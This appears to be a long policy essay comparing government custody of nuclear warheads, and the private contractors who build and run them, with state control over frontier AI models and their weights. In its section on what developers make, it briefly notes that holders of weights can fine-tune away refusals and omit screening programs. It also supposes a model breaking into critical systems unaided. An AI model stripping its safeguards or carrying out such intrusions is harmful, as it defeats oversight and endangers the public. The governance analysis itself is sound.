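# Private production and state custody: nuclear weapons, arms contractors and AI models

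## The comparison between arms makers and AI developers

Private firms in the United States build nuclear missiles without holding nuclear weapons. Could private firms build very powerful AI on the same terms? Arms makers and AI companies both already sell to the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War), and some writers on AI expect the government to deal with AI companies much as it does with arms makers.

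Private companies have long helped produce nuclear weapons on a large scale. PAX (2026), a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, lists 25 companies worldwide that produce them. It estimates that the outstanding contracts of three American firms are potentially worth at least $75 billion for Honeywell International, $28 billion for General Dynamics and $16 billion for Northrop Grumman. "Produce" here includes building delivery systems, the vehicles that carry warheads, such as General Dynamics's submarines and Northrop Grumman's missiles and bombers. Honeywell runs a government-owned factory that makes warhead parts. The federal government keeps the finished warheads, and only the president may order their use.

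Unlike nuclear weapons contractors, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their models with private money and sell access to the public. The military later became one of their many customers. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that four American AI companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. By May 2026 the Pentagon had also agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. No law or custom comparable to that for warheads determines what the AI companies may keep and what the state must hold.

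### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the comparison in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length manuscript published in June 2024. He had been a member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how people might keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does complex knowledge work at least as well as people do, could arrive as early as 2027. Superintelligence, meaning systems much smarter than humans, would follow soon after. In *The Project*, his chapter on the government's role, he predicts that the United States will have "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028.

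Aschenbrenner calls this a prediction, not a recommendation, although much of the chapter argues that it ought to happen. He draws the pattern from the history of the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to the president led to a committee and $6,000 for the physicist Enrico Fermi. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941, after most of the relevant scientists had come to believe that a bomb was possible. Aschenbrenner expects officials to respond to AI just as slowly at first and then just as suddenly, perhaps after a frightening demonstration such as a model breaking into critical computer systems unaided.

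From there he argues for a government project on several grounds. He expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful military weapon in existence, and thinks it absurd to leave it under the sole command of a chief executive or a non-profit board. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders already restrain the government's use of nuclear weapons, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He also doubts that any private company could keep out a determined Chinese espionage effort. A spy who copied a model's weights, the file that holds the finished system, would have "literally a copy of superintelligence". He fears that commercial rivals would ignore safety problems in their hurry, while a single project with a lead could stop to solve them.

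He thinks the state could do all this without taking the companies over outright, and that the Pentagon might work with the developers much as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Through defence contracts or a similar arrangement, the developers, the large cloud-computing companies and the government would form a joint venture, and the developers would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. Congress would fund it, the Senate might confirm the leading officials, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expects the military uses of superintelligence to stay with the state, and private firms to develop the civilian ones once the most dangerous period has passed. He compares this to Boeing, which built the B-29, B-47 and B-52 bombers with the military and then used the technology for the 707 airliner. Today, as he describes it, Boeing may sell stealth fighters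 only to the government but can sell civilian jets to anyone.

Aschenbrenner qualifies this in the chapter's first footnote. Private companies help develop components for nuclear weapons, he writes, but "they are never allowed to possess a completed and assembled nuclear weapon". He concedes that the main version of his own project is, by comparison, "unprecedentedly privatized, for the WMD reference class", that is, by the standard of other weapons of mass destruction.

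The footnote's concession is important because it concerns warheads, whereas Boeing and Lockheed Martin sell the Pentagon aircraft and missiles. Under Aschenbrenner's plan, private companies would be partners in the project that builds the AI, which he himself ranks with the warhead. He does not say which partner would own the model, which would guard it, or which could switch it off. He leaves the details as "a story for another day" and complains that hardly anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like.

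Kannegieter (2024), writing in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that the forecast's early date for AGI depends on assumptions that need much closer scrutiny. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to *Situational Awareness*, finds it believable that investment will keep growing, that it will produce AGI and that AGI will be essential to military competition, but denies that a government takeover follows.

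Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, rejects the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. He says his chips are used in video games, logistics and medical imaging, and that he recommends them to his own family, which nobody would do with an atomic bomb. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports his remarks and warns that talk of AI as a nuclear weapon may push governments into treating it as one. Aschenbrenner partly answered Huang's point in 2024, noting that nuclear technology had civilian uses too, and that private companies built nuclear power stations while the government kept the bombs. But a power station and a bomb are separate objects, and it is less clear that anyone can separate civilian AI products from military ones when both run on the same model.

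As of October 2026, the dates in the forecast are still ahead. President Trump has announced a "Super Intelligence Force" after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News (*Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary 30-day government examination of new models before release and rejected any system of licences. The Cairo Review describes the result as state access without formal state control. The companies still own and train the models. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) discusses a scheme in which the government brings AGI development under its direct control. That would go well beyond the current arrangement, and beyond the contractor arrangement that Aschenbrenner thought most likely.

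### Five powers over one thing

Employees of a private contractor assemble American nuclear warheads in a government-owned plant, so whether Aschenbrenner's footnote is true depends on what "possess" means. Words such as "have" and "control" are also ambiguous. It helps to distinguish five powers, which may all belong to one party or be divided among several.

An everyday case is a car that an employer leases for its staff. The leasing company owns the car, the employer's fleet manager keeps the keys and logbook, a sales director approves journeys, and an employee drives. A tracking company has fitted a device that can immobilise the car by radio.

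| Power | Meaning | Who has it over the hired car |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Legal ownership of a thing | The leasing company |
| Possession | Having the thing physically in one's hands or on one's premises, whoever owns it | The employee, while out on the road |
| Custody | Recognised responsibility for controlling access to the thing and its movement or transfer | The fleet manager |
| Technical control | The practical ability to make the thing work, change it or stop it working | The employee, who can drive it, and the tracking company, which can stop it |
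| Use authority | The recognised right to decide that the thing is used, and for what | The sales director |

Title, custody and use authority rest on law or agreement, while possession and technical control are matters of fact and can change hands without anyone's consent. A thief who drives the car away from a petrol station has possession of it and can operate it, at least until the tracking company acts, but has no title, custody or right to decide where it goes. An employee who takes the car to the beach on a working day is in a similar but less serious position.

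The power most readily discussed in public debate about AI is title, or legal ownership, usually under the name of nationalisation. In an interview with Time magazine, Trump said that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Asked in the same interview about nationalising the leading AI laboratories, he gave a flat no, according to TGcom24's *IA, ora le azioni in Borsa fanno gola a Donald Trump*. A shareholder owns part of a company, but the company keeps title to its property, so buying a minority stake would leave the models where they are, under the same guards and rules of use. The Cairo Review makes a related point by treating nationalisation as a question of custody, access, release and the final right to decide.

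In February 2026, a dispute became public between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who decides how the military may use Anthropic's Claude models. Neither side disputed that Anthropic owned the models. Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, answered that no single company could dictate policy beyond what Congress had passed (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026).

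A supplier can also keep technical control of a weapon that its customer possesses. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, an essay from the venture capital firm a16z, imagines that a private company called McBombalds invented the atomic bomb. McBombalds supplies bombs with a built-in switch that disarms them whenever they detect a population centre, but it can turn the switch off on the bombs in its own arsenal. A customer would possess a bomb but be unable to make it explode over a city. The essay suggests that Anthropic has much the same relationship with the American government, if AI is as powerful as Anthropic believes.

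### What an AI developer makes

A modern AI model begins as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern. During training, a program feeds the model text and other data, compares its output with the data, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times on thousands of specialised chips over weeks or months. The final numbers, called the weights, are the working model once they are loaded on suitable computers.

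The weights of a leading model may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce, yet the file fits on a few hard drives and can be copied cheaply, leaving the original in place. A hired car is in only one place at a time, so only one party possesses it, but possession of a model has to be determined separately for each copy. A developer that gives the government a copy still has its own.

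Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, partly so that they don't lose the whole run if hardware fails. A late checkpoint may be nearly as capable as the finished model, and it exists before any announcement, safety test or sale, so a rule that applied only to finished models would not cover it. The distinction between finished and unfinished is clearer for a warhead, because a partly built one does not explode.

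Inference means running a trained model to get output from it. It takes far less computing power than training, though a large model still needs a cluster of costly chips. Most customers never receive the weights. They send requests over a network to computers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Whoever operates those computers can log the requests, refuse some of them or cut a customer off.

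Fine-tuning is a further, much shorter round of training that starts from existing weights. Developers use it to make a model good at a particular job and to teach it to refuse certain requests. Someone else who has the weights can use it to remove those refusals. Some other safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and a person who runs a copy on their own machines can leave those programs out.

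Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to take, show what people can do once they have a model's weights. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* describes software developers who download Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek, modify them and run them on their own hardware. Any company with servers can offer the same models to its customers, and the Chinese firms that trained them cannot recall the copies.

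### Two answers

One answer to the opening question is that a state can divide the five powers over an AI model as it does for a warhead. A company builds the model, and the state takes custody of it and decides on its use. The Cairo Review predicts a looser version of this arrangement in the United States, modelled on the defence industry, with privately owned laboratories, security clearances, mandatory reporting and government priority in a crisis.

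The rival answer is that whoever possesses the weights also holds the other powers, because anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, alter it and use it for any task, even if a contract reserves those rights to someone else. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (Noahpinion), Noah Smith equates full private control of the most advanced AI with letting a company possess nuclear bombs. In *Anthropic and Alignment* (Stratechery), Ben Thompson argues that the United States could not tolerate the independent power such control might create, though he grants that present models do not rival its military.

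## Contractors that run government nuclear laboratories and factories

Nearly everyone who designs or builds American nuclear warheads works for a contractor, on a site that the federal government owns or controls. Officials call this arrangement government-owned, contractor-operated (GOCO). The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organised agency within the Department of Energy, oversees eight such sites. Its contractors had about 59,000 staff there in fiscal year 2022, while the agency had about 1,800. Those figures come from *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal spending for Congress.

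### Wartime origins

When the US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942, it had nobody who could build and run a plutonium factory. General Leslie Groves, who led the Manhattan Project, turned to the chemical company DuPont. Its directors hesitated, partly because critics in the 1930s had called the firm a merchant of death for its profits on explosives in the First World War. DuPont agreed to do the work for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The government would own the patents and bear any losses, and DuPont could leave once the war was over. The company built and ran the Hanford works in Washington State, on land the government had acquired. It left in 1946, and General Electric took over the same reactors.

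The army first planned to commission the scientists who designed the bomb at Los Alamos as officers. Several refused to do research under military discipline, so the University of California became their employer in 1943. The university handled the laboratory's pay and purchasing, though most university officials did not know the laboratory's purpose.

Sandia, which engineers the parts of a warhead other than the nuclear explosive itself, began as a division of Los Alamos. By 1949 the University of California, which ran Los Alamos, wanted to give Sandia up, and President Truman asked the telephone company AT&T to take it on as "an exceptional service in the national interest". AT&T ran Sandia without fee or profit until 1993. Martin Marietta, which soon became part of Lockheed Martin, then took over for a fee, as did Honeywell in 2017.

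DuPont, the university and AT&T had other work and did not need the contract. Most current operators are companies that larger firms and universities set up to hold a single contract and earn its fee. The government still owns the sites, as it did in 1943, but now relies much more on the fee to get good work.

### Who owns and does what

The agreement is formally called a management and operating contract. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 17.6* (2026) defines it as a contract under which a firm runs or supports a research, production or testing establishment on the government's behalf. The government must own or control the establishment, which must mainly serve the agency's own programmes. "Control" covers cases such as Kansas City, where a private developer built the present plant and leased it to the government.

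The government owns the plutonium, uranium and warhead parts, as well as any equipment the contractor buys for the site with contract money. Weapon designs are secret from the moment someone thinks of them, whoever that person works for, and nobody can patent an invention that is useful only in an atomic weapon. A contractor that loses its contract therefore leaves the designs behind, although its former staff still know them.

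The contractor hires, pays and manages the staff, but NNSA approves the yearly pay rises and the cost of benefits. GAO found that more than 30 kinds of personnel decision need NNSA's review or approval. The contractor may not supervise government employees, except incidentally while training them, and may not decide basic government policy. It also may not exercise police powers in the government's name, although the Federal Acquisition Regulation makes an exception for guarding a site.

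Federal programme managers, most of them in Washington, first set the requirements for a warhead or a building. Congress votes the money each year, and the amount of work changes with it. NNSA generally can't say in advance what a year of the work should cost, so it reimburses allowable costs instead of agreeing a fixed price. Site operators draw cash directly from a federal account, rather than sending in invoices and waiting for payment as ordinary contractors do. Officials are supposed to check once a year whether the spending was allowable.

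The operator's fee is separate from its costs and is either fixed or based on performance. Before each fiscal year, NNSA writes a plan of what it expects from the operator. At the end of the year it writes an evaluation, which it may use to decide how much fee the operator earns and, under some contracts, whether to extend the contract. Federal staff based at each site monitor safety, security and spending daily, and some of the larger subcontracts require their consent.

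No ordinary insurer would cover the possible cost of a serious accident at a plutonium plant. The Department of Energy therefore indemnifies its contractors against public claims from nuclear accidents, under provisions Congress added to the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (as amended to 2024). In its findings, Congress said the government may pay part of the public's losses and limit what the responsible parties owe. The department can fine contractors that break its safety or security rules, but the state carries most of the financial risk of a disaster, much as it did for DuPont.

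AI companies are far from this position by two of the regulation's tests for such a contract. Under the first, the government may insist on using its own facilities when private firms are unable or unwilling to use theirs, but AI developers already train models in data centres they own or rent. Under the second, the work should be largely separate from the contractor's other business, but the model a developer supplies to the Pentagon may be the same one it sells to other customers.

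### Changing the operator

NNSA contracts have generally run for five years, with options that can extend them to ten. In theory the agency can replace a poor operator at the end of any term. But the Federal Acquisition Regulation states that few firms can do the work, that a change may disrupt it, and that the government's ability to find a replacement is often limited. Under the regulation, officials should expect a real gain in performance or cost before they change operators.

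When the operator does change, the parent companies and senior managers leave and nearly everyone else stays. The Pantex plant in Texas, where contractor staff assemble warheads, has had several operators, and the present one is PanTeXas Deterrence. Its *General Terms & Conditions* (2025) for suppliers define "Company" as PanTeXas Deterrence and then list its predecessors, so that older paperwork naming Mason & Hanger or BWXT Pantex still applies. The Department of Energy contract for the plant also begins with a separate, paid transition period before the first five years of operation.

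The most recent change of operator at Pantex took four years. Consolidated Nuclear Security had run both Pantex and the Y-12 uranium plant in Tennessee since 2014. NNSA invited bids to run the two sites together in November 2020, and a year later it chose Nuclear Production One, a company belonging to Fluor and Amentum. The agency then cancelled the competition and terminated the award (NNSA, *Decisions uphold integrity of contracting process*), and said it would hold separate competitions for the two sites. In October 2022 it extended Consolidated Nuclear Security's contract at both (NNSA 2022). PanTeXas Deterrence won the Pantex contract in June 2024 and took over that November, but Consolidated Nuclear Security still runs Y-12. *GAO says more work needed on DOE procurements*, in the trade publication Exchange Monitor, describes the record of these awards as chaotic.

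The table lists the operators of the six main warhead sites as of 7 July 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026).

| Site and main work | Operator | Parent organisations | End of current term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos: design, plutonium parts | Triad National Security | Battelle, University of California, Texas A&M University | October 2028 |
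| Livermore: design | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum | September 2026 |
| Sandia: engineering of non-nuclear parts | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell | April 2027 |
| Pantex: assembly and dismantling | PanTeXas Deterrence | BWXT, Fluor, SOC, Texas A&M University System | October 2029, with options to 2044 |
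| Y-12: uranium parts | Consolidated Nuclear Security | Bechtel, Leidos, ATK Launch Systems, SOC | September 2027 |
| Kansas City: electronic and mechanical parts | Honeywell Federal Manufacturing & Technologies | Honeywell | September 2030 |

The University of California has been at Los Alamos, alone or with partners, for more than 80 years. NNSA has extended Honeywell's contract at Sandia by up to ten years beyond the date in the table, to April 2037, without seeking other bids. The extension could be worth about $63.55 billion, according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Extends Sandia Management Contract By Up to 10 Years*. The Pantex contract could last 20 years and be worth roughly $30 billion if NNSA takes up every option, according to BWXT, which leads the operator there.

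### One warhead at Pantex

Several sites share the work on the W88, a warhead that the US Navy carries on its Trident submarine missiles. Los Alamos designed the nuclear explosive, and Sandia designed much of the rest. Uranium parts come from Y-12 and electronics from Kansas City. The weapon's core is a hollow plutonium shell called the pit. Pantex stores thousands of pits, and *Pantex Plant*, the Department of Energy's page for the site's contract, lists pit storage and surveillance among the site's tasks, along with making high-explosive parts.

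Technicians fit the explosive around the pit in a round, heavily built room called a cell. Its roof holds tonnes of gravel and is designed to fall in and trap the plutonium if the explosive goes off. Other technicians then add the uranium parts, the electronics and the casing. The technicians work for a contractor, PanTeXas Deterrence. Federal staff oversee quality, and NNSA must accept the weapon before it counts as part of the stockpile.

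The armed guards at Pantex also work for the contractor, and the Atomic Energy Act allows the department to authorise them to carry firearms and make arrests. In 2007 they went on strike for 44 days over their conditions, and managers and guards from elsewhere had to stand in at the country's main store of complete warheads outside military hands. The department later considered making its guards federal employees but decided against it, largely because of the cost.

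The warhead leaves in a federal convoy run by NNSA's Office of Secure Transportation. The armed agents who drive and escort the trucks are federal employees. *Title 42* of the U.S. Code has made obstructing one of these vehicles a specific federal offence since December 2023, with a fine of up to $1,000. Military staff sign for the weapon at the Navy's base, and from then on the rules for military custody and for a presidential order to use it apply.

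| Stage | Title | Possession | Custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts at Y-12 and Kansas City | United States | Contractor staff | NNSA, through the contractor |
| Assembly and storage at Pantex | United States | Contractor staff, on government premises | NNSA, through the contractor |
| Road journey | United States | Federal agents | NNSA |
| Navy base | United States | Navy personnel | Department of Defense |

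The United States holds title to the weapon throughout, because it owned the parts before assembly. Custody at Pantex is harder to assign. NNSA has the recognised responsibility for the weapon, and the contractor may not move it off the site on its own authority. But NNSA has delegated the daily duties of custody to the contractor, whose staff lock the vaults, keep the inventory and control who comes in.

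### The ban on private possession

Aschenbrenner's claim that private companies may never possess a finished warhead is wrong if "possess" means physically holding one. PanTeXas Deterrence's staff handle completed weapons every working week, and its guards protect them at night. The government also possesses them in the sense that they are on its premises.

His sentence is much closer to the truth if it refers to a company acting for itself. Section 2122 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime for any person to knowingly manufacture, acquire, possess or use an atomic weapon anywhere in the world. The ban allows only what section 2121 provides for, with no general exemption for licensed companies.

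That other section, section 91 of the Atomic Energy Act, authorises a government agency to produce atomic weapons. The original text names the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work later passed to the Department of Energy. The agency may make weapons only to the extent that the president has expressly consented, and it must obtain that consent at least once a year. The president may also direct it to deliver weapons to the Department of Defense, or authorise that department to make or acquire them itself.

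Section 91 gives no company its own right to make or hold a weapon. A contractor's employees can lawfully assemble one because the president has approved the production and the agency has ordered it. If the agency ended the contract, continuing the same work would be a crime. The contractor can therefore possess a weapon only as long as the government allows, and has no right to keep it, sell it or decide what happens to it.

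Congress did not treat everything nuclear so strictly. The Act calls for government control over the possession and use of nuclear material "whether owned by the Government or others", so a private company can own reactor fuel under a licence. The ban also does not cover the missile or aircraft that carries a weapon if it can be separated from the explosive device, so arms makers face different rules for missiles and aircraft.

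Law alone would be a weak barrier against a company that already had the weapon, but at Pantex there are physical barriers too. The warhead is kept inside a government fence and normally leaves in a federal truck. The contractor's staff hold federal security clearances that the department can withdraw. To defy the government, a company would first need its own employees and guards to join in, and would then have to get a heavy, closely counted object past the federal authorities. The state has tolerated possession by a contractor under these conditions, which a firm with a warhead at its own factory would not meet.

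### Failures of security and safety

On 28 July 2012 three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through several fences at Y-12 and walked up to one of the most heavily protected buildings in the United States, which stores the country's highly enriched uranium. They did not get inside, but they painted slogans on the building, splashed it with blood and struck it with hammers before a guard challenged them.

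The Energy Department's inspector general reported on the intrusion that August. Important security cameras had been broken for months. Guards had grown used to false alarms, and some who heard the hammering took it for maintenance work. One contractor ran the plant and maintained its security equipment, and a second supplied the guards. The inspector general also blamed federal officials, who had relied on contractors' assurances that security was sound and missed signs that it was not. NNSA then placed the guard company under the plant's operator, B&W Y-12, which ended the company's contract that autumn.

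Los Alamos has stopped work for safety or security reasons more than once. In July 2004 its director suspended almost all operations after staff reported two disks of classified data missing and a laser injured a student's eye. Parts of the laboratory stayed closed for months, and investigators later concluded that the disks had never existed. In June 2013 another director halted work in the main plutonium building because of weaknesses in the precautions against an accidental nuclear chain reaction. Work there resumed in stages over several years.

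In February 2014, a drum of waste that Los Alamos had packed incorrectly burst in an underground repository in New Mexico, releasing radioactive material and closing the repository for almost three years. The Department of Energy cut the Los Alamos operator's fee for that year by about 90% and later declined to extend its contract. Triad took over in 2018. The University of California has been a partner in both operators.

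GAO has kept the Energy Department's contract management on its High Risk List since 1990 because weak oversight of contractors left the department exposed to waste, fraud and mismanagement. Cost overruns on NNSA's major construction projects grew from $2.1 billion in 2023 to $4.8 billion by June 2025, and their combined delays grew from 9 years to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs and delays on NNSA construction projects more than doubled since 2023* (2026). The Uranium Processing Facility at Y-12 is one of two projects that account for most of the cost growth. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reports that GAO blames poor early estimates and weak project management, and also ties oversight problems to NNSA's dependence on the operating contracts.

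Some of the weakness is in the cost estimates. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025), a September audit of construction subcontracts, compared the site contractors' policies with the 12 steps GAO recommends for a reliable cost estimate. No contractor's policy met, or substantially met, all 12.

The form of the contract can also make it hard to see where the money goes. NNSA spends more than $20 billion a year through nine operating contracts, and each site has traditionally had one contract covering everything. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, a September 2026 audit, found that only five of 21 large projects had a separate line in the contract. A separate line lets the agency attach a fee and an evaluation to that project alone, so an operator cannot offset a late building with good ratings on other work. NNSA officials replied that extra lines take extra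 staff to administer.

The agency is short of staff. Defense Daily's *GAO: NNSA Workforce Shrank Nearly 12%* (2026) reports that its federal workforce fell from 1,991 to 1,755 between the first quarter of fiscal 2025 and the second quarter of fiscal 2026, while its workload was the heaviest since the Cold War. Owning a site gives the government the right to inspect everything on it, but inspections require people who understand the work well enough to question those doing it. The contractors employ most of the people with that expertise.

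NNSA drew up 15 reforms after an internal review in 2022 and regards 11 as complete. GAO examined the plans for six of the reforms and found that most lacked clear goals or a way to measure results, so NNSA would struggle to know whether those reforms had worked.

### The case for contractors

Defenders of the arrangement first cite contractors' ability to attract skilled staff. A contractor can offer salaries outside the civil-service scales, hire quickly and bring in specialists from its parent companies. The universities give weapons scientists an academic connection that a government department might not. These advantages mattered in 1943 and still do, because a weapons laboratory competes with private industry for physicists and engineers.

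Continuity is the other main argument. NNSA (2026) said that extending the existing operator's contract at Savannah River, a South Carolina plant that handles tritium for warheads, would keep the workforce stable and focused while the agency evaluates bids for the next contract. But staff at these sites usually stay when the operator changes, so most of the continuity comes from the workforce and the site. A long contract protects the agency's relationship with the firm's senior managers, which is a smaller benefit, though a bad handover can still delay work by months.

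A less obvious defence of using contractors is that an expert who does not work for the department may find it easier to report that a weapon has a fault. Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories, who are contractors' employees, must give the government their own assessment of whether the warheads are safe and reliable, and the law requires that the president receive it unaltered. It is hard to know how much this independence matters in practice, since the laboratories depend on the same department for nearly all their money.

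The failures do not prove that the government should stop using contractors. At Y-12, both the companies and their federal overseers missed the warning signs, and a wholly government-run plant could have had broken cameras too. The failures are stronger evidence against handing over the work and then keeping too few government staff to check it. Scott Pappano, NNSA's second-in-command, seems to have similarly mixed views. He calls himself a fan of the present contracts but says he is "absolutely considering contracting differently", according to Defense Daily's *NNSA Should Approach Contracting Differently, Pappano Says*.

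### Britain's return to state operation

Britain tried the same arrangement and gave it up. Its Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE) designs, builds and maintains the country's warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. Contractors began running AWE in 1993 because ministers wanted private management for an organisation that was short of skilled staff and behind on construction needed for the Trident warhead. The Ministry of Defence kept the sites and the warheads, and its own armed police continued to guard them, so British contractors never had the guarding role that contractors have at Pantex.

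The first operator was a consortium called Hunting-BRAE. AWE Management replaced it in 2000. By 2016 Lockheed Martin, an American company, owned 51 per cent of AWE Management, and Serco and Jacobs owned the rest. The staff worked for a separate company, AWE plc, whose shares passed to whichever operator held the contract.

In November 2020 the defence secretary, Ben Wallace, announced that the ministry would end the contract early and take ownership of AWE plc, which it did on 1 July 2021. The government said that removing the commercial arrangements would simplify its relationship with AWE, make it more agile in managing the nuclear deterrent and give taxpayers better value. It also credited the contractors with bringing in useful commercial expertise, and said that AWE would keep buying specialist help from private firms.

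The background was cost overruns and delays. In January 2020 the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reported that a new warhead assembly building at Burghfield would cost about £1.8 billion, more than twice the original budget, and open six years late. The auditors found that the ministry had let construction begin before the design was mature and had agreed contracts that left the ministry with the financial risk. Ministers did not claim that the contractor had mishandled a warhead or tried to influence its use.

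The state could take AWE back with little upheaval because it already owned the land, the buildings and the warheads, and the employees stayed with AWE plc under a new shareholder.

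## Missiles, aircraft and satellite services: what the maker keeps after delivery

American law forbids a company to have an atomic weapon of its own but lets it build almost everything needed to deliver one. The difference comes from the Atomic Energy Act's definition of an atomic weapon, which the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon* reproduces. The definition covers any device that uses atomic energy and is mainly meant to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device. It excludes whatever transports or propels the device, if that is "a separable and divisible part" of it.

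Crews can remove a Trident missile's warheads without damaging them or the missile. A bomber can also be separated from the bombs it carries. The body of a nuclear artillery shell, a type of weapon the United States gave up in the 1990s, would be harder to separate from the explosive inside it.

Without the exclusion, missile makers would risk prosecution. GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* extends the criminal ban to anyone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon, and another extract on GovInfo gives the minimum penalty as 25 years in prison. If a missile counted as part of its warhead, its engineers could work only under the presidential approval that covers warhead production. Under current law, they work under ordinary defence contracts and follow the same secrecy and export rules as makers of other advanced weapons.

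A missile submarine also has a reactor, which uses atomic energy but isn't a weapon. A company would normally need a licence to build such a reactor. The Act (text on GovInfo) lets the president authorise the Defense Department to acquire reactors for military purposes.

### The makers of nuclear delivery systems

Four companies lead the main American programmes.

| System | Lead maker | Position in late 2026 |
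|---|---|---|
| Trident II, a submarine-launched missile | Lockheed Martin | In service since 1990, with work under way to extend its life |
| Minuteman III, a land-based missile | Boeing, with several firms now sharing the maintenance | In service since 1970 |
| Sentinel, the replacement for Minuteman III | Northrop Grumman | First flight due in 2027, service in the early 2030s |
| B-21 bomber | Northrop Grumman | In flight tests and early production |
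| Columbia-class submarine, which will carry Trident II | General Dynamics, with the shipbuilder HII | First boat under construction |

A company may handle an entire missile as long as no warhead is on it. Northrop Grumman (2026) announced that its staff had moved the parts of a Sentinel missile across the country that year to Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, where they stacked a complete inert missile on a test pad and took it apart again.

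Sentinel also shows how far the state depends on one supplier while a weapon is still in development. Costs rose so far that in 2024 the Pentagon withdrew the programme's approval for full development. It may restore that approval in December 2026, and the first flight should follow in June 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'*. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in September that officials were not "anywhere near a number" for the new cost, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM achieves vertical stacking ahead of 2027 initial flight testing* (2026). Northrop Grumman says it has invested more than $2 billion in the project since 2019, according to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*. That spending gives the company factories and expertise but no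 claim on the finished missiles.

### How a weapon passes to the state

A large weapon takes years to build, and few companies could wait until the end to be paid. The government therefore often makes progress payments, which cover a set share of the maker's costs during the work, and deducts them from the price at delivery. Under the standard contract clause, the government takes title to materials, parts and unfinished work as soon as the maker assigns them to the contract, so it can own a half-built missile that is still in the company's factory.

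American courts have disagreed about how complete this early ownership is. In 1982 the Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, treated it as security for the money the government had advanced, with priority over the maker's other creditors. The maker still normally bears the loss if fire destroys the unfinished work. Aircraft are a partial exception, because the Pentagon usually accepts much of the risk of damage outdoors or in flight before delivery.

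Inspectors from the Defense Contract Management Agency, part of the Pentagon, work inside the larger factories and check parts and records during production. Company pilots test-fly a finished fighter, followed by government pilots. An authorised official then formally accepts the weapon by signing a receiving report. Title passes at that signature, wherever the weapon is, unless the contract provides for an earlier transfer. Risk may pass at a different time, such as when a carrier collects the goods or when they reach their destination. After acceptance, the government can reject a weapon only on narrow grounds, such as fraud or a defect that inspectors could not reasonably have found, although it may also have a warranty.

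Refusing to accept delivery is one of the state's strongest forms of pressure on a maker. According to Defence Industry Europe's *GAO report says F-35 readiness declined in fiscal 2025*, the US government stopped taking new F-35 fighters for a year because the software for an upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 was not ready. Dozens of finished jets stood on Lockheed Martin's premises in the meantime, and hardly anyone worried that this gave the company military power of its own.

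The law allows this kind of possession for much the same reason it allows contractors to assemble warheads at Pantex. A private person who possesses an anti-aircraft missile, for example, commits a serious federal crime, but the ban does not apply to work under a contract with the United States. The maker also needs an export licence to sell abroad, and staff who handle secret parts need security clearances.

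The state lets an ordinary arms manufacturer keep finished weapons on private property, which it would not allow with nuclear warheads, probably because the company could do little with those weapons on its own. A fighter jet needs munitions, trained pilots, current intelligence and constant maintenance, and a rebellious manufacturer would face armed forces with hundreds more fighters. Even a few nuclear warheads in the wrong hands would matter much more, because a single one could destroy a city, which a missile without its warhead cannot do.

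### What the government did not buy with the F-35

The American armed services own more than 800 F-35s, keep them on their own bases and decide where they fly. Lockheed Martin, which builds the jet, and Pratt & Whitney, which makes the engine, have no right to veto a mission, but the services depend on both companies to keep the fleet working.

On average, American F-35s could fly at least one of their assigned missions 67% of the time in fiscal 2021 but only 44% in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). The share of time they could fly all their missions fell from 38% to 25%. The government shares the blame with the contractors. The programme office told GAO that it and the services had spent too little on spare parts and repair depots while concentrating on buying aircraft.

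Some of the trouble comes from missing technical data, meaning a weapon's drawings, manuals and repair instructions. The Pentagon generally gets unlimited rights to data that a company developed entirely with government money, and narrower rights where the company paid. By law it also gets unlimited rights to the data it needs for operation, maintenance, installation and training, except "detailed manufacturing or process data". Officials told GAO that some repairs require such data, so they and the companies argue over what the exception covers. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) asks Congress to settle the issue.

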